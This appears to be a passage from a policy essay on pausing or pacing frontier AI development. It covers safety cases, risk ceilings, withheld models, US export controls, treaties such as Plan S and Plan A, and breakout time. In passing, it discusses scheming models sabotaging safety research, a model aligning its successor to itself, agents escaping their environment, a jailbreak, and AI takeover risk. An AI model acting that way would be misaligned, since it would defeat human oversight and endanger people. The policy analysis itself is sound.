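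$$\frac{0.20/0.80}{0.0025/0.9975} \approx 100$$

The evidence therefore has to be about 100 times as likely to appear if the model is honest as if it is scheming. Few tests can distinguish the two that well, because a competent schemer would try to produce the same evidence as an honest model. Even with very optimistic assumptions, the essay's worked example misses a target of 0.25% existential risk by a factor of 13. Large amounts of safety research by earlier models might help, but somebody would then have to show that those models didn't sabotage it.

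How long a conditional pause would last depends mostly on how hard it is to make the risks very small. Amodei thinks developers can do this if they make the right choices, while Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown. If Lifland is right, a company that stops when its model fails, and sticks to that commitment, would pause for a very long time.

### Three kinds of trigger

Proposals differ in what would make a developer stop, and the choice matters most when the evidence is unclear.

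| Trigger | The developer stops when | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | A model shows a dangerous ability | Work continues |
| Failed safety case | Outside assessors find the argument for safety unconvincing | Work stops |
| Risk ceiling | Assessors estimate that the company's activities are riskier than the limit | It depends on their estimate |

A capability test is the most concrete of these conditions. For example, a rule might require a halt once a model can complete 80% of the steps needed to copy itself onto other computers. Everyone can see the threshold in advance, but if the test misses a dangerous capability, the developer carries on.

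A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system or activity is acceptably safe. The developer has to convince somebody, so not knowing whether a model is safe counts against the developer. Safety cases work well in combination with tests, because a test result can trigger the requirement to produce a safety case, so the company doesn't have to write one for every harmless model.

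A risk ceiling can cover everything a company does, including how it guards its models and what its staff would do in an emergency. Unlike the other two, it needs a number.

### One percent a month

In August the AI Futures Project said its best guess at the ideal regime was a ceiling of this kind, enforced through safety cases. Several outside groups would get employee-level access to each company and estimate its risk over a coming period. A company would be within the limit if a weighted average of these estimates, using the same weights for every company, did not exceed it.

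The project gave an illustration, with numbers chosen for the sake of example. Suppose that going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Suppose also that regulation could reduce this to about 40% without letting China get ahead. With three frontier companies, that works out at roughly 1% per company per month. The chance of at least one takeover over 18 months is

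$$1 - 0.99^{3 \times 18} = 1 - 0.99^{54} \approx 42\%,$$

so the figure is about right. But 18 months is how long the work would take at full speed, and the regime is supposed to slow it down. If it added a year, the same monthly risk would compound to about 60%, and the average would have to be below 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%. The 1% is itself an average. The project would set the maximum higher, since the early months are probably less dangerous than the later ones.

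The calculation also treats the companies' risks as independent. If all three used the same flawed method and either failed together or not at all, the total over 18 months would be only about 17%. With six independent companies, the total would be 66%, so a regulator that sets a limit for each company has to tighten it whenever another company reaches the frontier.

The project admits that 1% is "enormously high" and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Spread over the hours in a month, 1% is about 14,000 times that rate, and the outcome would be much worse than a plane crash. A 1% limit makes sense only to someone who expects the alternative to be worse.

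Assessors would also have to agree on what they were estimating. They could say a takeover has happened once a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or only once more than a billion people are dead. The project prefers an early marker, because governments may have lost the power to intervene by the time a late one is reached, but it concedes that early markers are vaguer and harder to agree on. At the time of the proposal, METR's published risk report contained no numerical estimates.

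### The case against relying on safety cases

By the end of November, the project's blog had published an argument against using this approach now, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026). It describes a regime in which, before deploying a model, a company must convince outside auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape control. If the auditors are unconvinced, development halts until the company has dealt with their concerns.

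Westover's first complaint is that deployment isn't the only source of danger. A company close to building a dangerous model already has most of the knowledge needed to build it, and security at AI companies is poor enough that a foreign state could steal that knowledge. An auditor who looks only at the next deployment has no reason to object.

He also thinks stopping at the last moment may not work, and compares it to driving at a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find the brakes weaker than expected. Other countries have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop later, and more reason to believe one that has already given something up by slowing down. A late halt might also leave too little time to negotiate an international agreement.

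His other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let the company proceed, and Westover expects them to approve dangerous models. Companies would then carry on much as before "with a stamp of approval". He adds that the regime might instead pause for too long and let an adversary get ahead. These worries are compatible, because auditors without a reliable method can make mistakes in both directions.

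The project's August argument addresses some of this. A ceiling on risk can do things that a general slowdown can't. If a company catches a model trying to align its successor to itself, the company should withdraw the model until there is a remedy, and halving the pace of development doesn't achieve that. A company that has to keep its estimated risk low also has a reason to adopt safer methods, such as designs whose reasoning people can read, or even algorithms that are ten times less efficient. The August version also covered a company's "ongoing operation", so an assessor could count weak security as a risk. Westover's complaint about deployment therefore applies mainly to a narrower version.

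However, the same post warned that assessors would come under pressure, that theft and copying by rivals were hard to include in a short-term estimate, and that a hostile government could use subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. It also suggested trying simpler measures first and put the risk ceiling last. So the group has changed its emphasis more than its position. Westover still wants a science of risk assessment, but he would start with a stopgap, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research, and develop the science in the meantime.

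Researchers have begun to work out what a convincing case would contain. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines one for a slightly superhuman system that does AI research inside the company. Debate is a training method in which AI models argue against each other and a judge picks the winner, in the hope that honest arguments are easier to defend. The sketch assumes a low-stakes setting, where a few mistakes are tolerable and continued training keeps the error rate down. This requires good security around the system. OpenAI's agents got out of their environment 14 months after the sketch appeared, which casts doubt on whether current practice meets that requirement but doesn't undermine the sketch's logic.

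Another response, from Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, is to apply the check earlier, before a company's own staff can use a model in their work. That would cover the period when a new model could sabotage research or help build its successor, though a thief could still steal the weights.

annawang has worked out a version with a fixed testing period. A developer would send an auditor a hash of each new checkpoint. (A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, and a hash is a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the weights.) For at least ten days, rising perhaps to 90, staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The rule would apply once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, which closes the gap that Amodei's wording leaves.

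Training could continue during the wait. annawang considered blocking training too, but thought that developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing in response, and that better methods would accumulate unused. An auditor could release a checkpoint early in an emergency, such as when a harmful model was already loose and the new one could counter it.

This rule guarantees time to look for problems, but not that anyone will find them or that the company will act on them. An auditor can check that the company has followed it without settling what a good safety case contains. Westover's objection about the missing science is hard to answer at the moment. Cotra thinks outside evaluators have a valuable role in checking safety cases, but she agrees that the evidence has to come first. She wants companies and investigators to publish much more of it, so that other scientists can judge whether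 the evaluators are any good.

### Withholding a finished model

A developer that thinks a model is too dangerous to release can also keep it in-house and continue its research. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026, according to Reuters.

Withholding a model prevents a good deal of misuse, because criminals can't use it and rivals can't train their own models on its outputs. It doesn't prevent theft of the weights or control what the model does inside the company. It also keeps the model from defenders who would have used it to find and fix holes in their own software. A limited release to trusted organisations reduces that problem, but someone has to choose the organisations.

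Withholding a model also means that the public judges AI by outdated models. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a chart from METR's October report to compare the models available to Anthropic's staff with those available to its customers on each day from late February to late September 2026. The average gap was about 5 points on a capability index. If this is the index Kaplan used in his reply to OpenAI, the gap is somewhat smaller than the step from o1 to o3. Voters and legislators who try the public model will therefore tend to underestimate what exists, and more so the longer a company withholds its best work.

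Brinton would allow companies to use only publicly released models for their own research. A company that thought a model too dangerous to release then couldn't use it for research either, so withholding it would slow the company down. He doesn't think this rule would be enough by itself. It would also give companies a new reason to release a model they had doubts about, since their researchers couldn't use it until then. A regulator would probably have to pair the rule with some check on releases.

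### What Washington did in June 2026

The US government has already made companies withhold models. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order providing for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models, with a clause disclaiming any mandatory licensing. The legal site Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without existing statutory authority or a new act of Congress.

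Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls instead. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic turned both models off for every customer that night to be sure of complying, as Kahn (2026) also reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

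The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic believed the concern was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that other public models could find the same flaws, and that no developer could release a new model if a narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. But it also suspects that no developer can currently make a model proof against every jailbreak, and if that is right, a threshold that any jailbreak could meet would rule out every model.

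The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Access began to return the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by a risk-intelligence company, quotes OpenAI's objection to this arrangement becoming "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

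Both episodes were short, at 19 and 12 days, and both concerned access. As Anthropic described it, the directive did not stop the company's American staff from using the models or training new ones. Including the withdrawal of Fable raises Brinton's average gap to 5.4 points. The two interventions were poorly specified as conditional pauses, because the public didn't know what had triggered them or what would end them.

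Critics on the left and right described the result similarly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it involuntary preapproval, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected to an arbitrary system that acted after the fact. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* adds that the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. The think tank mainly fears that a president could show favouritism by secretly holding up one company's model while letting a competitor's through. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts. RANE worries instead that such limits will slow American companies and help Chinese ones sell their models abroad.

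Even so, the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments. Both want a law that sets out the procedure. The Center would include disclosure requirements and a right to go to court.

### Bills that would let the government block a model

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been discussing a body of their own to test advanced models before deployment. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the talks to a July essay in which Hassabis proposed something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Such a body could agree on tests fairly quickly, but its members would be the companies whose products it might have to stop.

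*The strongest AI bills yet*, a December article in Transformer, describes three major proposals before Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations, give the government power to block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

In September, OpenAI backed an earlier version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. The revised version has no binding federal safety standards, so a company might not know in advance what would get its model blocked, which was one of the complaints about June. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. Like a safety case, this puts the burden on the developer, but the company could still use the model internally without approval.

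The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would intervene most directly in the companies. It would put government evaluators inside them, make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow more than twentyfold in that time.

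## A full pause, and agreements between companies or states

A full pause doesn't rely on tests to catch dangerous models, so it appeals most to people who expect the tests to fail. It is also much harder on developers than a cap or a waiting period, and it can't last long unless their rivals stop too. So people argue about who would join a pause as well as how dangerous AI is.

### The case for stopping early

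The most detailed plan, which includes a draft treaty, is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They don't think developers are on course to solve alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) before building AI that far outperforms humans at everything. They write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and that no government would accept such a risk from a nuclear plant. In one survey they cite, however, only 38% of the researchers who answered put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. Someone who thinks the chance is 2% could still accept the argument.

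Supporters of a pause want to stop early because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous. If a developer trains a model past that point, the model could do catastrophic harm just by running, and governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. Waiting also puts more chips in more places, which makes any later pause harder to enforce.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is less sure that a pause would work in practice, though he thinks its opponents often avoid the basic point. He argues that "our plan is to die" if they admit that humanity might survive only by holding AI back and still refuse to prepare for that.

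### What Plan S would ban

The AI Futures Project calls the MIRI proposal Plan S. Its central rules limit the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train a model:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed if US and Chinese inspectors on site approve it |
| Less than 10²² | No approval needed |
| More than 10²³, on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

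Between 50 and 100 models were already over the ceiling by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could go on using existing models, and the treaty body could make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars. Many of the models over the ceiling have public weights, so nobody can recall them, but the last rule in the table would stop developers from improving them much.

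Within 120 days, owners would have to put any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s can do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so the largest unmonitored cluster would need

$$\frac{10^{24}}{1.6 \times 10^{16}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds},$$

or two years at full speed, to reach the ceiling.

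This protection weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below a single chip within three years to keep the same protection, and ordinary computers would eventually be dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to about two years of progress at that rate. Plan S would therefore also ban research into better methods for frontier models, which it calls "controversial and normally a bad idea".

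A council consisting at first of the US and China would run the agreement. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. Members could respond to a project that broke the rules with diplomacy and sanctions, and if those failed, they could take steps to disrupt it. A weakness of the draft is that a surprise inspection needs the council's unanimous approval, so the US or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The other country could still use its spies, and would presumably find a refusal suspicious.

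The pause would last until alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI and the American lead, and would create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They also wrote in 2025 that the political will for it did not exist.

### Stopping first and negotiating afterwards

Lifland thinks the US should pause AI research as soon as possible, without waiting for a treaty, to gain time and show China that it is serious. He thinks the US should then try very hard to negotiate, and resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless.

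Arms talks can be slow. The US and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START treaty in 1991. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The US and China would have to negotiate much faster than the Cold War negotiators did, or settle for a partial deal and build on it. MIRI's plan allows for this by starting with transparency measures and adding the restrictions later.

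Pausing first could also weaken China's reasons to sign. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the AI Futures Project's own treaty proposal, argues that China would accept a deal partly because it is losing and would prefer an enforced tie to a loss. If the US stops and China doesn't, the gap shrinks every month. But Chinese leaders who believe that Americans only want to stay ahead have little reason to negotiate, and a pause that gives up some of the US lead is better evidence of good faith than a speech. Lifland's order makes most sense if mistrust is the main obstacle. The US could preserve some of China's incentive to sign by setting a date on which it would resume without a deal, though that would put a deadline on the talks.

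### "Infeasible and undesirable"

Amodei rejects a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI's benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely.

The argument about authoritarian states applies to a pause that only democracies join. Plan S would also bind China, so to use the argument against Plan S, Amodei would also have to show that China wouldn't sign or would cheat. He does want the US to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls on chips.

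The lost benefits are a stronger objection to a pause. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a pause of decades would lead to an enormous number of deaths that AI could have prevented. Plan S would allow specialised medical AI, but that may not be enough if the cures depend on highly capable general models. Supporters of a pause can only answer that a small reduction in the chance of extinction is worth more. Whether it is depends on how much a pause would reduce that chance, and on how much one cares about people who are not yet born.

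Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts that careful work can make the risks very small but doesn't argue for it. Anthropic's strategy is to build frontier models responsibly so that other companies copy its practices, and Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe this claim because nothing else would justify that strategy. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models, but he doubts that the same will be true of superintelligence and considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

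Leicht, who would like AI to advance more slowly, worries instead that a country that pauses may have to resume from a worse position. Its rivals may have caught up, and voters and politicians may have lost patience with restrictions, leaving less support for the next attempt to slow down. To answer this, Lifland would have to show that the US could gain something lasting during the pause, such as a treaty or better safety methods.

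### Chips and ideas that pile up

The overhang objection to the 2023 letter, that a pause stores up progress and then releases it all at once, applies to longer pauses too. Suppose that developers stop training new models for two years, while their stock of compute and the efficiency of their methods each triple every year. Their first run after the pause could be equivalent to one with

$$3^2 \times 3^2 = 81$$

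times the compute they had before. They could have got there without a pause too, so in this example the pause delays nothing by the time it ends, and everyone meets a much stronger model with no practice on the ones in between. Carlsmith lists this among the ways that restraint could backfire.

The example is a worst case, because chips and methods probably wouldn't improve at full speed during a pause. Companies that can't sell better models have less reason to buy chips, and researchers learn a lot from building frontier models. A pause can also cover more than training. Plan S bans the research, which would remove one factor of nine if the ban worked. Monitored chips could still accumulate.

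Developers also don't have to use everything they have stored up all at once when a pause ends. A regulator could let them triple the size of their training runs, study the result, and then let them triple it again. The overhang objection is therefore strong against a pause that simply expires, as the one proposed in the 2023 letter could have after six months, but much weaker against one that ends in steps. It becomes strong again if the pause collapses, because a country that leaves a treaty won't follow the treaty's schedule for resuming, and other countries may feel they have to keep up with it.

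### What to do with the extra time

In 2023, Amodei's main objection to pausing was "what would you do with the extra time?" He now thinks researchers could use it to study current models, which he considers "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Researchers can watch the models misbehave, change how they train them, and check whether the behaviour goes away. He adds that the public needs time to decide how it wants to use AI.

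That last point somewhat undermines his view of 2023. Alignment research may have been premature then, but governments could have used the time to track chips or start talks with China, neither of which required advanced models. Scher and colleagues think world leaders will need years to deal with problems such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power, even if alignment proves easy. The 2023 letter may still have been a bad idea, since a six-month pause would have given little time for any of this. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz, who is much more worried than Amodei, also calls the letter a mistake.

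The critics also disagree with Amodei about whether an extra year or two would be enough. Lifland doubts that researchers could learn in that time, even with AI models helping, how to align superintelligence with high confidence. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough.

Much of this depends on whether AI can do the alignment research. A thousand capable models working for a year might achieve more than human researchers could in several decades. But Scher and colleagues warn that any model capable of solving the problem may already be dangerous. Someone would also have to check the work of models that might undermine it. Carlsmith is more hopeful about automated research, but points out that automated researchers would need time too, so the pace of development still matters.

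Amodei's argument could also be used to postpone a pause indefinitely. If researchers can learn more from the models of 2026 than from those of 2023, they can presumably learn more still from the models of 2028, and the same reasoning could justify waiting again. Anyone using the argument to decide when to pause has to say at what point the extra danger of a better model outweighs what researchers could learn from it.

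### How far a violator would have to go

Arms controllers use "breakout time" to mean the time a country would need to build a forbidden weapon after deciding to break the rules. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that others would have time to notice and respond. In an AI agreement, a permitted level of capability can be too high even if it is harmless in itself, because a violator starting from that level would need less time to reach a forbidden one.

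Recursive self-improvement makes the problem worse, because better models speed up the remaining research. Suppose progress is proportional to the level already reached, and let $c$ be the permitted level as a fraction of the dangerous one. The breakout time is then

$$T = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{1}{c},$$

where $k$ measures how fast the violator can work. If it takes 24 months to reach the dangerous level from 60% of it, it takes only about 10.5 months from 80%. Raising the permitted level halves the distance but cuts the time by more than half. Real progress won't follow such a neat formula, but the conclusion only requires that better models help researchers work faster.

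A treaty can lengthen the breakout time by reducing $k$, mainly by limiting how many chips a violator could get. It could also lower $c$ by making developers delete their best models, although a violator could still start from the best model with weights already public. Scher and colleagues considered having governments dismantle the existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. They decided to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and to rely on monitoring to catch violators in time.

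This is a good argument for stopping early, but it is in tension with Amodei's argument about extra time, because the models most worth studying would also give a violator the biggest head start.

### Who stops, and who can carry on

Every version of a pause leaves somebody free to continue, and including more developers makes it harder to arrange:

| Who stops | What it requires | Who can continue |
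|---|---|---|
| One company | A decision by its managers | All other developers |
| All US companies | A law, or an agreement that the law allows | Chinese developers, about six months behind |
| The US and China | A treaty that each can check | Developers elsewhere, perhaps a couple of years behind |
| Nearly all states | Pressure on those that refuse | Secret projects |

Both estimates of the gap come from the MIRI researchers in 2025, and the size of the American lead is disputed. The estimates are of how long others would need to reach the frontier as it stood when the pause began. Nobody knows how much longer it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

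A company that stops alone can still delay its own most dangerous work and set an example. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project doesn't expect a company to do this, partly because it doesn't expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead to give up.

### Agreements between companies

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way for companies to pause together. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the relevant work and tell the others, who would pause related work. They would then analyse the problem and add safeguards, resuming only once the safeguards met a set standard.

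This improves on an ordinary conditional pause because a company that reports a danger doesn't fall behind for it. But a company in last place might be too eager to report a failure, since it would lose little from a pause that also stopped the leader. The developers would need to agree on the tests in advance, and preferably have someone else run them.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other, or submit to a common auditor whose findings would trigger a pause for all of them. A government could also legally require them to pause.

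Competition law is a serious problem for an agreement between companies. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rivals to hold back better products looks a lot like one. A safety motive may not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that it had to ban its members from competing on price because cheap work would endanger the public. An AI company could argue that a pause for safety differs from a ban on price competition, but its lawyers would probably not want to rely on that argument.

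Each company could still decide to pause without coordinating with its rivals, and could obey a law that required everyone to pause. Using a common auditor is less clearly legal, since a court might see the companies' promise to follow the auditor as the same agreement in another form. This is presumably why Amodei wants the government's help with coordination. An antitrust exemption could permit specific safety agreements while forbidding the companies to discuss prices or divide up customers.

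A joint pause could protect the current leaders from everyone behind them, which is a reason to keep the law strict. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow down, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a post on a personal blog, similarly describes a halt by competitors as convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in, since its income would continue. This risk doesn't make a pause wrong, but it is a good reason for a government to set the terms, and perhaps to let smaller companies catch up to the limit while the leaders wait.

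### Plan A and Plan B

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a detailed story about an international deal that delays superintelligence. In its Plan A, the US and China reach the deal in 2029, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, while the group thinks it would arrive in 2030 in this scenario without the deal. The group recommends Plan A but doesn't predict that governments will adopt it.

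According to *Introducing Plan A*, whose author also wrote some of the scenario, the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones, and put them all in data centres that each side could audit. From the early 2030s, they would gradually raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s, they would stop at models about as capable as the best human experts and run huge numbers of them in heavily guarded data centres to work on alignment.

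Plan A therefore includes a pause, but at a much higher capability level than Plan S. It accepts a shorter breakout time in exchange for better help with alignment. Its designers prefer this partly because they don't expect any deal to last. The arms-control regime that began with START survived for a few decades, and the Iran deal barely lasted two years. If a treaty breaks down before the safety work is finished, the race starts again.

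They also worry about hidden chips. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That looks optimistic if methods keep improving at their historical rate. At a threefold gain every year, the hidden 1.5% could do as much after

$$\frac{\ln(1/0.015)}{\ln 3} \approx 3.8 \text{ years}$$

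as all of the chips could do at the start. A secret project could also read everyone else's published research. Publication may slow the search for better methods, since companies can't keep what they find to themselves, and the decade depends on a slowdown of that kind.

Carlsmith's essay helps explain why Plan A would publish the research anyway. He thinks it would be hard for several countries to judge whether a new model is safe without sharing how it works. Full publication avoids this problem but also gives everyone the methods. The two countries would rely on what the project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", which roughly means that each could destroy the other's AI data centres if the deal broke down.

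People who dislike slow growth might not find Plan A very slow. Rodriguez and Cox, who made a video about it, note that the economy still roughly doubles every year under it, and only 8% of Americans have paid work. *Introducing Plan A* describes an imagined cure for cancer by 2035, within Amodei's range for curing most diseases. These benefits depend on the later parts of the plan going well, and the story assumes the American government makes only good decisions. In *Plan A*, a follow-up on further research, Larsen (2026) acknowledges that the group still has "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy.

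Plan B is the fallback if China won't agree. The US would resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing to China, and would try to slow China down. This is quite close to what Amodei wants now. He would slow American companies, restrict China's access to chips and pursue talks at the same time. Lifland would pause first and turn to Plan B only if negotiations failed, because he thinks the American lead is far too short for the years of safety work he expects will be needed.

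The US and Chinese governments have at least started talking. Ahead of a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda. Amodei later welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't limit research, but it could help each government learn of an accident in the other country before having to guess what caused it.

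## The argument that rivals make stopping useless

Amodei's case against a pause relies partly on China, and AI companies make much the same argument about each other. If one developer stops, somebody less careful will take the lead, and the world will be no safer. For the argument to work, five things have to be at least roughly true:

1. Rivals will continue if the developer stops.
2. They are close enough to overtake it during the halt.
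3. They would be more dangerous in front than the developer is.
4. The developer can lower the total risk by staying in front.
5. Its halt would not slow the rivals down.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, makes this argument briefly. Under earlier versions, Anthropic promised to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and won't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. Anthropic writes that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful ones could no longer do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

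Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, which doesn't make it wrong. But if Anthropic stopped, the fastest remaining developer would set the pace. That developer might be nearly as careful as Anthropic, and the least careful one would matter only if it were also fast.

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a single developer can hold back. A developer that is ahead can "burn" its lead by slowing down without falling behind, as in the "surgical" pause. It can also drop out of the race and let others pass. The argument about rivals counts mainly against dropping out. It limits how long a developer can burn its lead, but it gives no reason to preserve the whole lead.

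### Whether rivals would carry on

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, quotes this as an example of the belief that AI is an arms race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did.

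Carlsmith thinks AI may be different, and gives an example with invented numbers. Suppose a government believes the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the competitor rushes, the government should rush too, because that lowers the risk and leads to a world it likes better. But if the competitor holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and winning may well not be worth that. Each side then wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

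In a stag hunt, each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a government that announces that its rival will never cooperate gives the rival a good reason not to. But a rival who thinks the danger is imaginary will rush whatever it expects others to do, and wouldn't even want an agreement under which everyone slowed down, as Carlsmith accepts. Whether rivals will continue therefore depends on what particular people in Beijing or San Francisco believe, which game theory can't settle.

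### Whether they could overtake

Whether rivals make a pause useless depends on how long it lasts. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and a rival with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. Methods might improve more slowly during a pause, or faster if AI models do more of the research.

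A halt of a few weeks would therefore give a distant rival little chance of catching up. Anthropic's American competitors are much closer, so the argument that rivals make stopping useless is stronger for a single company than for a country.

A rival that catches up may still be far from building something catastrophic, in which case the paused developer has time to resume.

### Whether a rival would be worse

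Most developers presumably think they are more careful than their competitors, and most of them must be wrong about at least one competitor. A company's view of its own safety is therefore poor evidence that a rival would be more dangerous. Some developers are more careful than others, though, and an outside assessor with inside access to several of them could tell which. If the rival that would take the lead is just as careful, the argument loses most of its force.

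Besides accidents, people usually fear that an authoritarian rival would succeed in controlling superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else, perhaps permanently. Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit that a halt could make this more likely. He suggests two reasons. Some doubt that anyone could control superintelligence, in which case it hardly matters who builds it. Others think that even permanent tyranny would be far less bad than extinction. He doesn't think either reason justifies ignoring the problem.

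*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the winner of such a race might not gain a decisive advantage over the losers, and that wanting to stop an adversary from gaining one is as much a reason to seek an agreement as to race. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, go further and deny that the contest with China is a race or that it is worth running. These objections are strongest if AI spreads quickly between countries, and weaker if a lead of a few months can grow by itself, as it might when AI models do the research.

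The value premise also needs a limit on how much risk it can justify. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. Some people would defend that choice, but they would have to say how bad they think the rival's victory would be compared with a catastrophe.

### What a developer gains by staying in front

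A leading developer can study the most advanced models, set an example and, if its lead is long enough, slow down near the end of the race. Anthropic's policy mentions the first two. But staying in front uses researchers and chips that could otherwise go to safety. According to *Against racing to AGI*, racing would make technical safety research less likely to succeed and would raise other risks, including nuclear instability.

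A company that dropped out could still do and publish safety research. Carlsmith points out that such a company could probably put more of its resources into this than before. It would gradually lose access to the best models, which Amodei considers the ones most worth studying, so its research might become less useful after a year or two. It could avoid this if a competitor let it study newer models.

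A lead also gives safety research extra time only if the leader slows down at some point. If it never does because a rival is always too close, the remaining benefit is that a more careful company takes the risks, which depends on the claim that its rivals are worse.

### Whether a halt would slow the others

Rivals copy from the leader. The AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. An economic model discussed below also implies that rivals would slow down if one firm credibly committed to going slowly.

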